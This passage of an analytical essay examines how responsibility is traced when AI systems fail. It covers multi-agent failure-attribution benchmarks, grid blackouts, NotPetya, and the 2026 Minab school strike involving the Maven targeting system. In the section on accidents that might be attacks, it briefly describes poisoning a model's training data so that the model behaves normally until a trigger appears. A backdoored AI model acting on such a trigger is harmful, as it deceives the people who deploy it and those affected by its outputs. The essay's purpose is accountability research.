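Chen and colleagues also let the AI investigator use replay. It chose up to three suspect steps, reran the system as far as each one, changed the request to prevent the suspected mistake, and observed the next three steps. This raised its accuracy in identifying the step at fault to 33.3%, a gain of only about seven traces out of 220. Accuracy in identifying the component at fault rose by even less.

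The AI investigator was less accurate when it did not have the right answer to the original task. Without replay, its accuracy was then 59.1% for the component and 26.1% for the step. Investigators of the warehouse strike at least know that the building was a food depot, but in a benefits case people may still disagree about whether the claimant was entitled to the money.

Early mistakes were particularly hard to find in one of the three systems, Magentic-One. The AI investigator found the step containing the mistake in 52% of cases when it came in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it came in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effects until much later. An inquiry that begins with the last thing to go wrong could miss an early mistake for the same reason.

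### The results of October 2026

Two papers from October 2026 reused Who&When's hand-crafted traces, which come from Magentic-One and are longer than the rest, at about 29 steps on average.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models. Claude Opus 5 identified the agent responsible for the failure 82% of the time. The best score for identifying the faulty step was 39%, from Claude Opus 4.8. All the percentages are multiples of 1/28, which suggests a test set of only 28 traces. If so, Opus 4.8 found 11 of the faulty steps and Opus 5 found 10, a difference too small to show which model is better at finding them.

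In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a specialised method and tested it on all 58 hand-crafted traces. It works backwards from the visible failure to find which steps used information from which earlier ones, and looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing. A language model then judges which correction would have made the task succeed. With the much older GPT-4o, the method performed nearly as well as the newer models.

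| Test | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best methods on Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | about 54% | about 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Liao and colleagues, hand-crafted Who&When | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best models on hand-crafted Who&When | 82.1% | 39.3% |

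The rows come from tests with different traces and rules, so they don't form a neat trend. But in every test, finding the component was much easier than finding the step.

Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of seven small models, to see whether the activations contained more information about the faulty step than the models' answers did. On the hand-crafted traces, the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen never identified the right step with two ways of asking, and identified it 7% of the time with a third. A probe identified it 29% of the time. For all seven models, the probes identified the step more accurately than the models' answers did, on both parts of the benchmark.

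The comparison is a little unfair because the probes learned from labelled failures and the models that answered directly did not. The researchers therefore also found the parts of each model that attended most to the faulty step and strengthened those parts' influence on the answer. This usually improved the answers, which suggests that the models had not been fully using information they already contained.

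This result is of interest to anyone building a better AI investigator, but it is limited as forensic evidence because the probes examined the models used to find the fault rather than the agents that had failed.

### How much do these scores matter?

Automatic attribution may not matter much for a single strike. The experts who labelled the Who&When dataset needed less than half an hour per failure on average, and an inquiry into four deaths can take far longer. Automatic attribution matters more to an agency with 50,000 disputed benefit decisions, which could never have experts read every trace.

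Full traces, which record what each component had read, made the AI investigator much better at finding the faulty step, even though the neural networks were just as opaque in both conditions. An agency can choose to keep such records, so this result supports the institutional view of where the obstacle lies. But good records evidently don't make every failure easy to trace, since the AI investigator still missed the right step about seven times in ten with full traces, and the experts disagreed among themselves.

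The two benchmarks also define the decisive mistake differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. The first agent is at fault under Who&When's rule, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have saved the task. The checker is at fault under TraceElephant's rule, because the system could still have recovered until the checker missed the error.

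TraceElephant's rule depends on who had a duty to catch the mistake, which a trace alone cannot establish. In the warehouse case, deciding who had that duty would determine whether an inquiry focused on the integrator who connected an old map or on an analyst whose job was to check it.

### From a component to a person

None of these tests tries to find a responsible person. A correct answer looks something like "the web-browsing agent, step 12".

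For the army's report summaries, failure attribution might correctly identify the summariser at the step where it left out the news about the clinic. A full trace would contain the word limit and perhaps the model version, but it would not normally show who had set the limit or why, or that the cloud host had just installed an update.

Researchers have paid much less attention to records that would fill this gap. Ren and colleagues checked studies of trading agents for five kinds of record: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link between each order and the intention behind it, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. No study had all five, and the most complete had three. Human intervention was among the least often recorded.

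One design in their survey does tie each order to a recorded authorisation. In tests, the software blocked all 36 attempted unauthorised actions and allowed all eight valid ones. If the army had used something similar, the record would identify the commander who approved the strike, who was probably already known, but not the integrator or the officer who lowered the threshold.

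## How the problem differs from failures of and attacks on critical infrastructure

Investigators of power cuts and cyberattacks also speak of attribution. After an accident, they use the word to mean finding out which component failed and who had a duty to prevent the failure, and after an attack, they use it to mean identifying the outsider who did it. When a state's own AI system harms someone, people often know who was operating it, so an inquiry mainly has to find out which decision inside the institution produced the outcome, and why.

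This makes the warehouse strike more like an accident than an attack. Comparing it with accidents in critical infrastructure should help show how much of the difficulty of tracing responsibility comes from AI. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water and communications whose failure would seriously harm society. Power grids are a demanding comparison because many companies run them together and a fault can spread across several states in minutes.

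### Tracing the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. The US and Canadian governments set up the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force to investigate, and it published its findings in the *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

The trouble began in the control room of FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio. At 14:14 its alarm software stalled. It was supposed to alert operators whenever important equipment changed state, but nothing alerted them that it had stopped. The server running it failed at 14:41. A backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but didn't check with the control room that the alarms were working.

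Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched trees and switched off. All three were carrying less than their emergency limit, so they failed because the trees were too tall, not because overloading had made the lines sag too far. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Another major line failed just before 16:06, and the blackout then spread within minutes.

The investigators could reconstruct much of this because electricity obeys known laws. If several lines connect the same two places, power divides among them in inverse proportion to their impedance, which is roughly how strongly each line opposes the current:

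$$\text{share of line } i = \frac{1/Z_i}{1/Z_1 + 1/Z_2 + \dots + 1/Z_n}$$

Three lines with impedances of 1, 2 and 2 carry 50%, 25% and 25% of the power. If the first line switches off, the others must carry 50% each, twice as much as before. Engineers can do this kind of calculation for a whole grid with a computer model. The Task Force used such a model and found that at 15:05, just before the first line failed, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures, including the loss of that line. This ruled out several suspected factors as direct causes, such as low voltages earlier in the day and power stations that were out of service.

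Physical evidence confirmed the role of the trees. Relays, the devices that disconnect a line when they detect a fault, had recorded a pattern typical of a short circuit through a tree. Investigators used the first line's data to locate the fault and found the remains of a tree there, with burn marks more than 35 feet up. They also checked the lines' history for earlier tree contacts, in case the marks were old.

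Putting events in order was harder because the blackout involved more than 800 of them, most within about six minutes, and many recorders' clocks were not synchronized. If one clock is three seconds fast, two failures that happened two seconds apart can appear in the wrong order, and an effect can look like a cause. The Task Force recommended that recorders synchronize their clocks using GPS satellites.

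Recorded phone calls showed what people could have known. At 14:32 a neighbouring company phoned FirstEnergy about a line that had briefly switched off, and the operator dismissed the report. FirstEnergy later said it had discovered the loss of the first of the three lines after a call at 15:36. The investigators found nothing in the logs or transcripts to show that it knew of the loss before the blackout. An inquiry into the warehouse strike would need similar evidence to check the commander's account of what was on the screen.

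The alarm failure took much longer to explain. According to The Register (2004), engineers from GE, which made the software, went through about a million lines of code. They reproduced the failure in a laboratory by adding delays while feeding alarms into the program. About eight weeks after the blackout, they found a race condition, an error in which the result depends on which of two processes gets to the same data first.

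The result could depend on timing that nobody recorded, as with language models on a busy server. But GE's engineers eventually found a defect, and everyone could agree it was one because alarm software is supposed to raise alarms. Investigators might explain every step inside the warehouse model that led to the score of 0.74 without finding a comparable defect. The model had learned from its examples as intended, and no specification defined what score this building should get.

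### Blame after the causes were known

The Task Force linked causes to the organisations that had a duty to prepare for things going wrong. Its investigators worked backwards from the blackout and asked whether each event could have happened without a proposed cause or combination of causes. If it could, they dropped the proposal. Testing combinations would catch both errors in the farmers' cooperative case, because the errors pass the but-for test only together. The investigators counted a failure to act as a root cause if someone could feasibly have prevented a key event and had a responsibility to do so.

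The investigators identified four groups of causes. FirstEnergy had not properly studied the weaknesses of its network, its operators did not understand what was happening that afternoon, and it had not kept trees away from its lines. The organisations responsible for overseeing the wider grid had also failed to give it effective help.

NERC, the industry body that wrote the grid's reliability standards, also placed responsibility on the people and organisations in charge of controlling the trees. "Blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose," it wrote in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004).

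FirstEnergy cleared trees on a five-year cycle, which was consistent with industry practice. Consultants found that its tree management was within the normal range, but that the normal range was inadequate. NERC had no tree-clearing standard to judge the company against. FirstEnergy could therefore say that it had done what other companies did, and AI developers can use the same defence.

MISO, the regional body responsible for overseeing FirstEnergy's part of the grid, lacked the authority it needed over the company because FirstEnergy had not signed the relevant agreement. The Task Force concluded that MISO should have issued instructions anyway.

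Some journalists blamed the programmers. ADTmag's *Don't shoot the developer* (2004) objected to this when FirstEnergy was under orders to install the necessary fixes and replace the alarm system. FirstEnergy had not been running the latest version of the software, and the alarms had failed before, though the company said this kind of failure was new. The race condition explained why the alarms stopped, but not how to divide the blame between GE and FirstEnergy.

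The investigators also didn't get all the evidence they wanted. Many owners of power stations said little about why their plants had shut down, and some grid operators said that such data was commercially sensitive. In the US, the energy secretary had legal powers to inspect and copy records, but in Canada the Task Force had to rely on volunteered information. The investigators could use physics to fill only some of the gaps in the records, and the Task Force concluded that what happened to all the generators might never be fully explained.

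### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The cascade of failures took about 90 seconds, and restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication.

European officials grade grid incidents by severity. According to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*, the blackout received a grade that triggers an inquiry under EU rules, so no politician had to decide whether to investigate it. A 49-member panel of grid operators, regional coordinators and regulators carried out the main investigation, which meant the industry was partly investigating itself. According to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, the panel's chairs came from two grid operators that the blackout had not affected, so they were not defending their own companies.

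In October 2025, the panel published a factual report on the state of the grid, the sequence of events and the restoration. ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) introduced that report. The panel published its final report, on causes and remedies, in March 2026.

Investigators of the 2003 blackout could point to particular trees, but the 2025 Iberian blackout had no comparable cause. The panel found that oscillations, weak voltage control, differing practices for regulating voltage, sudden drops in output and disconnecting generators interacted. Voltage rose quickly, and generators disconnected one after another. The panel called it a "perfect storm of multiple factors", according to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026).

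The Expert Panel (2026) told journalists that its purpose was to understand the root causes and help the industry learn. People may speak more freely to such an inquiry than to one that can punish them, but someone else must then decide who was at fault.

In Spain, that argument was still going on in December 2026. The head of the association of large electricity companies blamed Red Eléctrica, the national grid operator, for the blackout. She said it had ignored earlier warnings about voltage control and had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from power stations whose rotating machines help keep the grid stable (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026). In October the competition regulator, the CNMC, had criticised Red Eléctrica for poor coordination and warned that nobody had ever fully tested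 the process for restoring power (González, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, 2026).

The CNMC had about fifty cases to decide. It expected to close them in March 2027, leaving Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reported in December that the first fines it proposed were for minor breaches, with a maximum of €600,000. Only three cases were in the most serious category, including those against Red Eléctrica's parent company and the utility Iberdrola, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

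More than eight months after the panel explained the blackout, the regulator had still not decided who should be held responsible for most of it. But the parties were at least arguing about things a regulator could check, such as how much synchronous generation was running that day. The families of the four warehouse workers could not make such a specific complaint, because they would not know that the alert threshold existed or that someone had lowered it.

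### Finding the attacker

In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to computers around the world. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that it caused $10 billion in damage across 65 countries. NotPetya spread by itself but followed instructions its makers had written, so analysts could learn what it did by studying the code. They then had to find out who was behind it.

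Malik and colleagues divide that job into three levels, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. *Technical attribution* establishes whose system carried out the operation. *Operational attribution* establishes who deployed it, using a record of which unit or commander configured and activated it. *Command attribution* establishes whether the person who authorised the deployment knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful ones.

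This is a proposed framework and not settled law. It combines tests from different sources, including the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations. It still helps to organise what people know about an attack.

For NotPetya, most of the public evidence concerns the first level. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The evidence included a password-stealing tool, data-wiping code from earlier operations by the Russian hacking group Sandworm, and the use of some of the same computers as in the 2016 break-in at the World Anti-Doping Agency. Each clue would be weak on its own, since attackers can copy each other's tools and route an operation through someone else's computers. Malik and colleagues consider the case strong because independent clues point to the same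 state.

They rate the operational and command levels as undocumented. The rating may be slightly harsh for the operational level, since prosecutors indicted six people. But an indictment is only an accusation, and no public record shows who gave the order to activate NotPetya or who approved letting it spread beyond Ukraine.

Strong technical evidence doesn't always answer those questions. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, also left such evidence, but the public knows about its authorisation only from journalists' reconstructions, which do not identify the unit or commander who authorised it.

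The questions at all three levels are easy to answer in the warehouse case. The system belonged to the army, a known unit was using it, and a known commander approved the strike. The inquiry would still have to determine whether the commander should have known better, but it would know whom to ask. It would not yet know who had lowered the threshold or accepted a two-year-old map. The framework helps an outsider trace an attack to the attacker's chain of command, but much of what matters in the warehouse case happened among engineers and contractors outside that chain.

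Malik and colleagues point out that a state can settle all three levels internally when it authorises an operation, even if outsiders never can. Their claim that this information is "always available" to the state is too optimistic if the army has not recorded which version of the system it deployed or who configured it. The state still has an advantage over NotPetya's investigators, because it can order its own staff to hand over whatever information exists.

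A government may be less keen to trace responsibility when its own AI system kills civilians than when it has suffered an attack, because it may be investigating itself rather than looking for an attacker. Nayak and colleagues note that the state's legal responsibility does not depend on whether a person or a machine carried out the act, but establishing that responsibility doesn't identify the individuals who made the decisions.

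### When an accident might be an attack

Sometimes investigators don't know at first whether they are dealing with a failure or an attack. The Blaster computer worm was spreading across the internet when the August 2003 blackout happened. In *Blaster and the Great Blackout*, Schneier asks whether the worm might have contributed to FirstEnergy's computer failures. The timing made this plausible, and another worm had affected systems at one of the company's nuclear plants earlier that year. The cause turned out to be the bug in the alarm software, as Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout* recounts.

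AI could make this distinction harder to draw. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) points out that an attacker can poison a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. If an enemy paid one of the contractor's labellers to mark food depots as munitions stores, the resulting model might look much like one whose labellers had followed a bad labelling guide.

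The images and labels would be the best evidence. If one labeller had repeatedly departed from the written guide, the investigator would have a suspect. If everyone had followed the guide, the mistake would probably have come from the person who wrote it. An army that had kept only the finished model might be unable to tell sabotage from carelessness.

### The cases compared

| | 2003 blackout | 2025 blackout | NotPetya | A state's own AI system |
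|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Specification** | Alarms and relays had defined jobs, but there was no standard for clearing trees | Grid rules existed, but practices for controlling voltage differed | Written instructions that analysts could study | Often a measured error rate, but no specified output for each new case |
| **Repeatability** | Engineers simulated the grid and reproduced the alarm fault | Experts reconstructed events from operating data | Analysts could run a copy on an isolated computer | Good for a fixed model with saved inputs, poorer for an agent on a vendor's server |
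| **Recorders** | Many, with clocks that disagreed | Extensive data from across the grid | Traces in code and on computers, but no public orders | Whatever the agency and its suppliers chose to log |
| **Investigating body** | A joint task force of two governments | A panel with chairs from unaffected grid operators | Foreign prosecutors | Often the agency or army itself |
| **Secrecy** | Investigators signed confidentiality agreements, and some companies supplied little data | The panel published a 472-page final report | The attacking state concealed its orders | Classification, trade secrets, or both |
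| **Can investigators locate the fault in one part?** | Yes for the alarm failure, no for the whole blackout | No | They could identify the harmful code, but not who ordered its use | Sometimes, as with an old map, but seldom inside the model |

An AI system can be easier to investigate than a power grid in one respect. An army can rerun a fixed image model as often as it likes, but nobody can repeat the 2003 blackout in Ohio to see whether the same lines fail. The blackout's investigators still had an advantage, mainly because they could compare the grid's behaviour with physical laws and with written descriptions of what its parts were for.

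### Grids are complex, and they use AI too

Power grids can also be complex and opaque, even though they are not neural networks. The Iberian blackout had no single faulty part. In 2003, according to the Task Force, some grid companies treated their own control software as a "black box" and therefore left it out of their risk assessments. The software's makers could read its code, but the companies had decided that understanding it was someone else's job. Kroll says institutions do much the same with AI.

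This objection seems right about complexity. An outcome with many interacting causes is hard to trace whether or not AI is involved, and the number of contractors behind the warehouse model doesn't make it different in kind from a power grid.

The line between the two cases is also becoming less clear because grid operators have begun to use AI. Sharma and Pursiainen describe four ways of dividing the work between people and AI. AI may act alone, for example to balance a grid within milliseconds. A person may supervise it and step in if necessary, or may have to approve each important action. In a crisis, people may set the goals and limits within which the AI works. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that giving operational decisions to AI blurs responsibility among designers, operators and owners. They are arguing about where problems are likely to arise, not studying an actual blackout.

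For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed managers and specialists at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. Interviewees at all but one said staff were using AI tools without approval, and the exception had blocked such tools early on. One interviewee estimated that "close to 80 or 90%" of staff used them. Some of the users were administrators with special access to computer systems.

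The interviewees reported no unapproved use of AI in safety-critical operations, and the researchers found no major incidents. The percentages are also managers' guesses about what their staff do. But Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues are right to worry about what would happen after an accident. Rules for critical infrastructure assume that an operator knows what systems it has, can observe what they do, and can reconstruct their behaviour afterwards. None of these assumptions holds when an employee uses a chatbot on their own phone.

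If a grid engineer followed such a chatbot's advice on rising voltage and disconnected the wrong equipment, the grid's recorders would show when the equipment disconnected, perhaps to the millisecond, but not that the engineer had asked a chatbot or what it had answered. Investigators could still use physics to work out how the failure spread, but they would face the same difficulty as the warehouse inquiry in explaining the decision that started it.

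### Differences of kind and of degree

Most of the differences in the table are matters of degree, and institutions can reduce them. The investigators of the 2003 blackout recommended synchronised clocks only after struggling without them. North American reliability standards were also voluntary then, and the Task Force's most important recommendation was to make them compulsory. Armies and agencies could likewise require their suppliers to keep better records. Better records would not locate every fault. AI investigators often miss the decisive step even with full traces, and the grid investigators could not explain every generator shutdown either.

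The lack of a specification for individual outputs is closer to a difference in kind. A relay is supposed to disconnect a line under stated conditions, so engineers can test whether a particular relay did its job. The warehouse model was supposed to be right most of the time, so it could be wrong about the food depot and still be as accurate as its test report stated. The inquiry is therefore left to judge the decision to use the model there.

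This difference comes from machine learning, not the kind of institution that uses it. If a grid company used a learned model to predict which lines would fail, its investigators would have the same problem with a wrong prediction. But a benefits agency that used a written income limit would have a clear specification to check each decision against.

Mistakes in the work governments use these systems for can also be harder to notice than infrastructure failures. When the grid failed in 2003, fifty million people knew at once. But the records of the warehouse strike might show a successful attack on a munitions store, and a benefits system that wrongly stops a payment might record that it prevented a fraud. A human analyst could make the same mistakes, so AI is not what makes them hard to notice, but it can make many more such decisions before anyone checks them.

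An army could copy how grid operators investigate accidents by investigating every strike above a certain level of civilian harm and appointing a chair from outside the command that carried it out. Both rules would be improvements. But the severity of a blackout is obvious from the loss of power, whereas the army would first have to find out that the people it had killed were civilians, for example four workers at a food depot.

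## Whether human approval fixes responsibility in military targeting

Armed forces that use AI to find targets have a standard answer when asked who is responsible: a person approves every strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave this answer in March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he said, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

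A real strike on the first day of that war is a good test of this answer. On 28 February, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Journalists have pieced together much of the chain of decisions behind the strike, mostly from anonymous officials. Somebody evidently approved the target, but the public apparently still doesn't know who.

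### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building used to be part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* describes satellite images that show the building and the base sharing a compound in 2013. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of people apparently playing in the courtyard.

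The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the database of possible targets, which still listed the school as a military site. Every entry has a number and an agency that is supposed to keep it up to date. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. Anyone with access to the database should be able to find out which.

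According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, an analyst recorded in 2019 that the site had changed, but did so in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The main target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its replacement is years late, and US government auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Many people could have foreseen then that outdated entries would lead to strikes on the wrong buildings, even though nobody could have predicted that a missile would hit this particular school.

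Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The Office of Senator Kaine (2026) complained in a letter that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Whether the reviewers were careless depends on what they could see. If their software didn't show the 2019 note and their images were years old, they may have checked the entry against the same outdated information that had produced it.

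Central Command officers then used the DIA's data to create the strike coordinates. At least one more review should have followed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that planners choose a fixed site like this well in advance and that military lawyers scrutinise the target list. Reviewers normally recheck the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can have software compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, but Albergotti could not establish whether anyone had asked for this.

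Commanders can also order target vetting, which checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. Vetting is optional, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it before the Minab strike. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

Some databases contained warnings that the intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency". If this account is right, the commanders can't say they had no reason to doubt their information. But Cohen doesn't say which commander saw which warning, or what the warning on the school's entry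 said, if it had one.

Approval usually comes from a three-star commander, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive. The Washington Post's sources differed on what the military thought it was hitting. One said officials had identified the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. An inquiry would need to know which the approver had in mind, because the checks that would have exposed the mistake might be different for each target.

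### The death toll and the unpublished report

Foreign researchers could not visit the site, and Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war, so counts of the dead differ. AP reported an early total from Iranian state media and later a count by Airwars, which spent months checking names against public sources. RIA Novosti's *Хегсет* (2026) gives the Iranian government's figures. Crust News, a small partisan site, gives the local prosecutor's count in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

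| Who counted | Total dead | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, early figure in AP | 168 | None given |
| Iranian government, in RIA Novosti | 182 | 168 pupils, 14 teachers and other staff |
| Airwars, in AP | 157 to 168 | Names for 157 people, including 123 children |
| Minab prosecutor, in Crust News | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, 10 others |

The number 168 is the total in one count and the number of pupils in another, which may explain much of the disagreement. Airwars' range is probably the most reliable because it starts from named people.

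The US military learned quickly that it was responsible. Analysts finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, according to Cohen's sources. Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* that the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation by 11 March.

The DIA would normally carry out a third stage after a strike like this, in which analysts review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. By early July nobody had ordered it. Central Command had also allowed only a handful of officers to see what investigators learned from interviews. A US official told Cohen that the formal investigation, led from outside Central Command, was supposed to replace the third stage.

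The investigators submitted their findings in April, and Central Command kept them for further examination. The official said this was because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. This fairly describes the problem of many hands and could explain why a final report took a long time, but it is a much weaker reason for giving Congress nothing. Senators demanded both the full investigation and an unclassified version in a July letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). After a US strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

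According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had told staff to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. Hegseth said on 20 October that the investigation was continuing and that the Pentagon would publish the results in due course. By early December, it had apparently not done so.

Journalists have already established a good deal about the Minab case without any power to demand documents, although President Trump said in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." Much of the missing information is about who did what, and the military can ask its own staff about that. On this point, the case supports the view that institutions create the responsibility gap.

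### What Maven did in the campaign

Maven, a program built by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data. Albergotti describes staff planning strikes by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. The program can suggest targets, help rank them and recommend munitions. At the start of the war it also used Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. According to The Washington Post's sources, Maven suggested targets in Iran, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance.

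According to Airwars, the US military first said publicly in February 2024 that Maven's algorithms had helped it identify targets for particular strikes, after it hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The Iran campaign was much larger. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

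Maven's role in the targeting of the school is still unclear. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the site had probably been on a target list already, in which case no model discovered it. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive role in choosing it. But planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and one of the Post's sources didn't know whether the school was among them. Even if the entry was old, Maven could have moved it up the list or displayed it alongside targets that analysts had checked the day before.

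An inquiry would look at different people depending on which of these happened. If Maven only passed on the old entry, investigators could concentrate on whoever was supposed to maintain the database and whoever designed the screen. If a model had classified the building as military from an image, they would also have to ask who tested that model and accepted its error rate. With good logs, investigators could tell which it was.

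### People at fault, or people relying on software?

In March, Albergotti's sources said that people rather than AI were to blame. Human analysts had failed to notice changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have prevented it and the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

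Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) objects to treating "human error" as separate from the software. A reviewer's decision follows a long process of collecting, sorting and classifying intelligence, and software may have influenced several of those steps. The software can pass an old mistake along very quickly, and people may examine evidence less carefully once a machine has selected it.

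The same article also mentions opacity as a risk, but little of what is publicly known about Minab suggests that it played a part. Anyone could have understood the error in the database entry, and the 2019 note was presumably written in plain language. An army that used no neural networks could have bombed the school for the same reason.

In September, Bloomberg published an account of the Pentagon's unreleased findings that partly reconciles the two readings. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026) lists the findings as outdated intelligence, satellite images not updated in time, and excessive trust in AI. Khaama Press' *تحقیقات پنتاگون درباره حمله به مکتب میناب ایران* (2026) adds that staff had wrongly expected Maven to detect old data and were under pressure to carry out more than 1,000 strikes in 24 hours. Both summaries are second-hand, so the details could be wrong.

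If they are right, Albergotti's sources correctly identified the original mistake but left out part of the reason it went uncorrected. Maven could have contributed to the strike without choosing the school, because people believed it would catch an error they might otherwise have looked for themselves.

An investigator would then ask why the staff believed that Maven checked the age of its data. If a training course or a senior officer had told them so, they would have a reasonable excuse, and whoever gave them that assurance would have to explain why. If they had only assumed it, they would be more to blame, as would any supervisor who knew this and did nothing.

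It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without AI. The old entry would still have been there, but without Maven, Central Command might not have been able to attack 1,000 targets in a day, and a slower campaign might have left time to check this target. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their programmers intended, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

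### Crootof on blaming the process

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) says that the real problem is a "deeply flawed decision-making process for target selection", and that arguing about whether AI was involved is a distraction. If investigators confirm that AI played a part, people will be tempted to blame the technology and leave that process unchanged.

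Crootof compares Minab with earlier American mistakes in Afghanistan. A strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people in 2015, and the Kabul strike killed ten in 2021. Crootof argues that in both cases operators took ambiguous information as evidence of a legitimate target. Operators would still make this error without AI, but AI makes it more dangerous because it increases the number of targets each operator can engage.

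The Pentagon had already begun to deal with such mistakes. In August 2022 it published a plan to reduce civilian harm, and it then hired about 166 people to carry it out. Under Hegseth, it scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts. A former official at one of the offices Hegseth cut told AP that the office had stopped updating no-strike lists, which name protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, according to The Intercept (2026).

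This seems the best account of Minab so far, because it explains why the checks were weak as well as why the entry was wrong. The timing also fits, though it doesn't prove that the old offices would have caught the mistake, since the 2019 note went unnoticed all the years they were at full strength.

Blaming a process risks leaving nobody in particular to answer for it, as with the September 11 commission's report. Crootof partly avoids this by holding the Pentagon's leaders responsible for the cuts. An inquiry would have to go further and ask who decided that the target database could wait for its replacement, who left the analyst's tool unconnected, and who allowed commanders to bypass the warnings.

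### How well people check a machine

Cooper's answer depends on the person who approves a strike being able to catch the machine's mistakes. That person may miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

Crootof's example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian passenger plane in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had labelled the plane with a fighter jet icon. The crew had data that contradicted the label, including the fact that a fighter is half the size of a passenger plane, but they fired anyway.

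The US Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had correctly recorded the plane climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending. The crew had therefore accepted the system's wrong label for the plane and overlooked its correct altitude data. They may have trusted the computer too much, but they also seem to have seen what they expected to see during a fight with Iranian boats.

Experiments can separate these explanations better than a single disaster can. In one of the largest, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants could receive advice that supposedly came from either a human analyst or an AI system, and descriptions of the adviser varied in how competent they made it sound.

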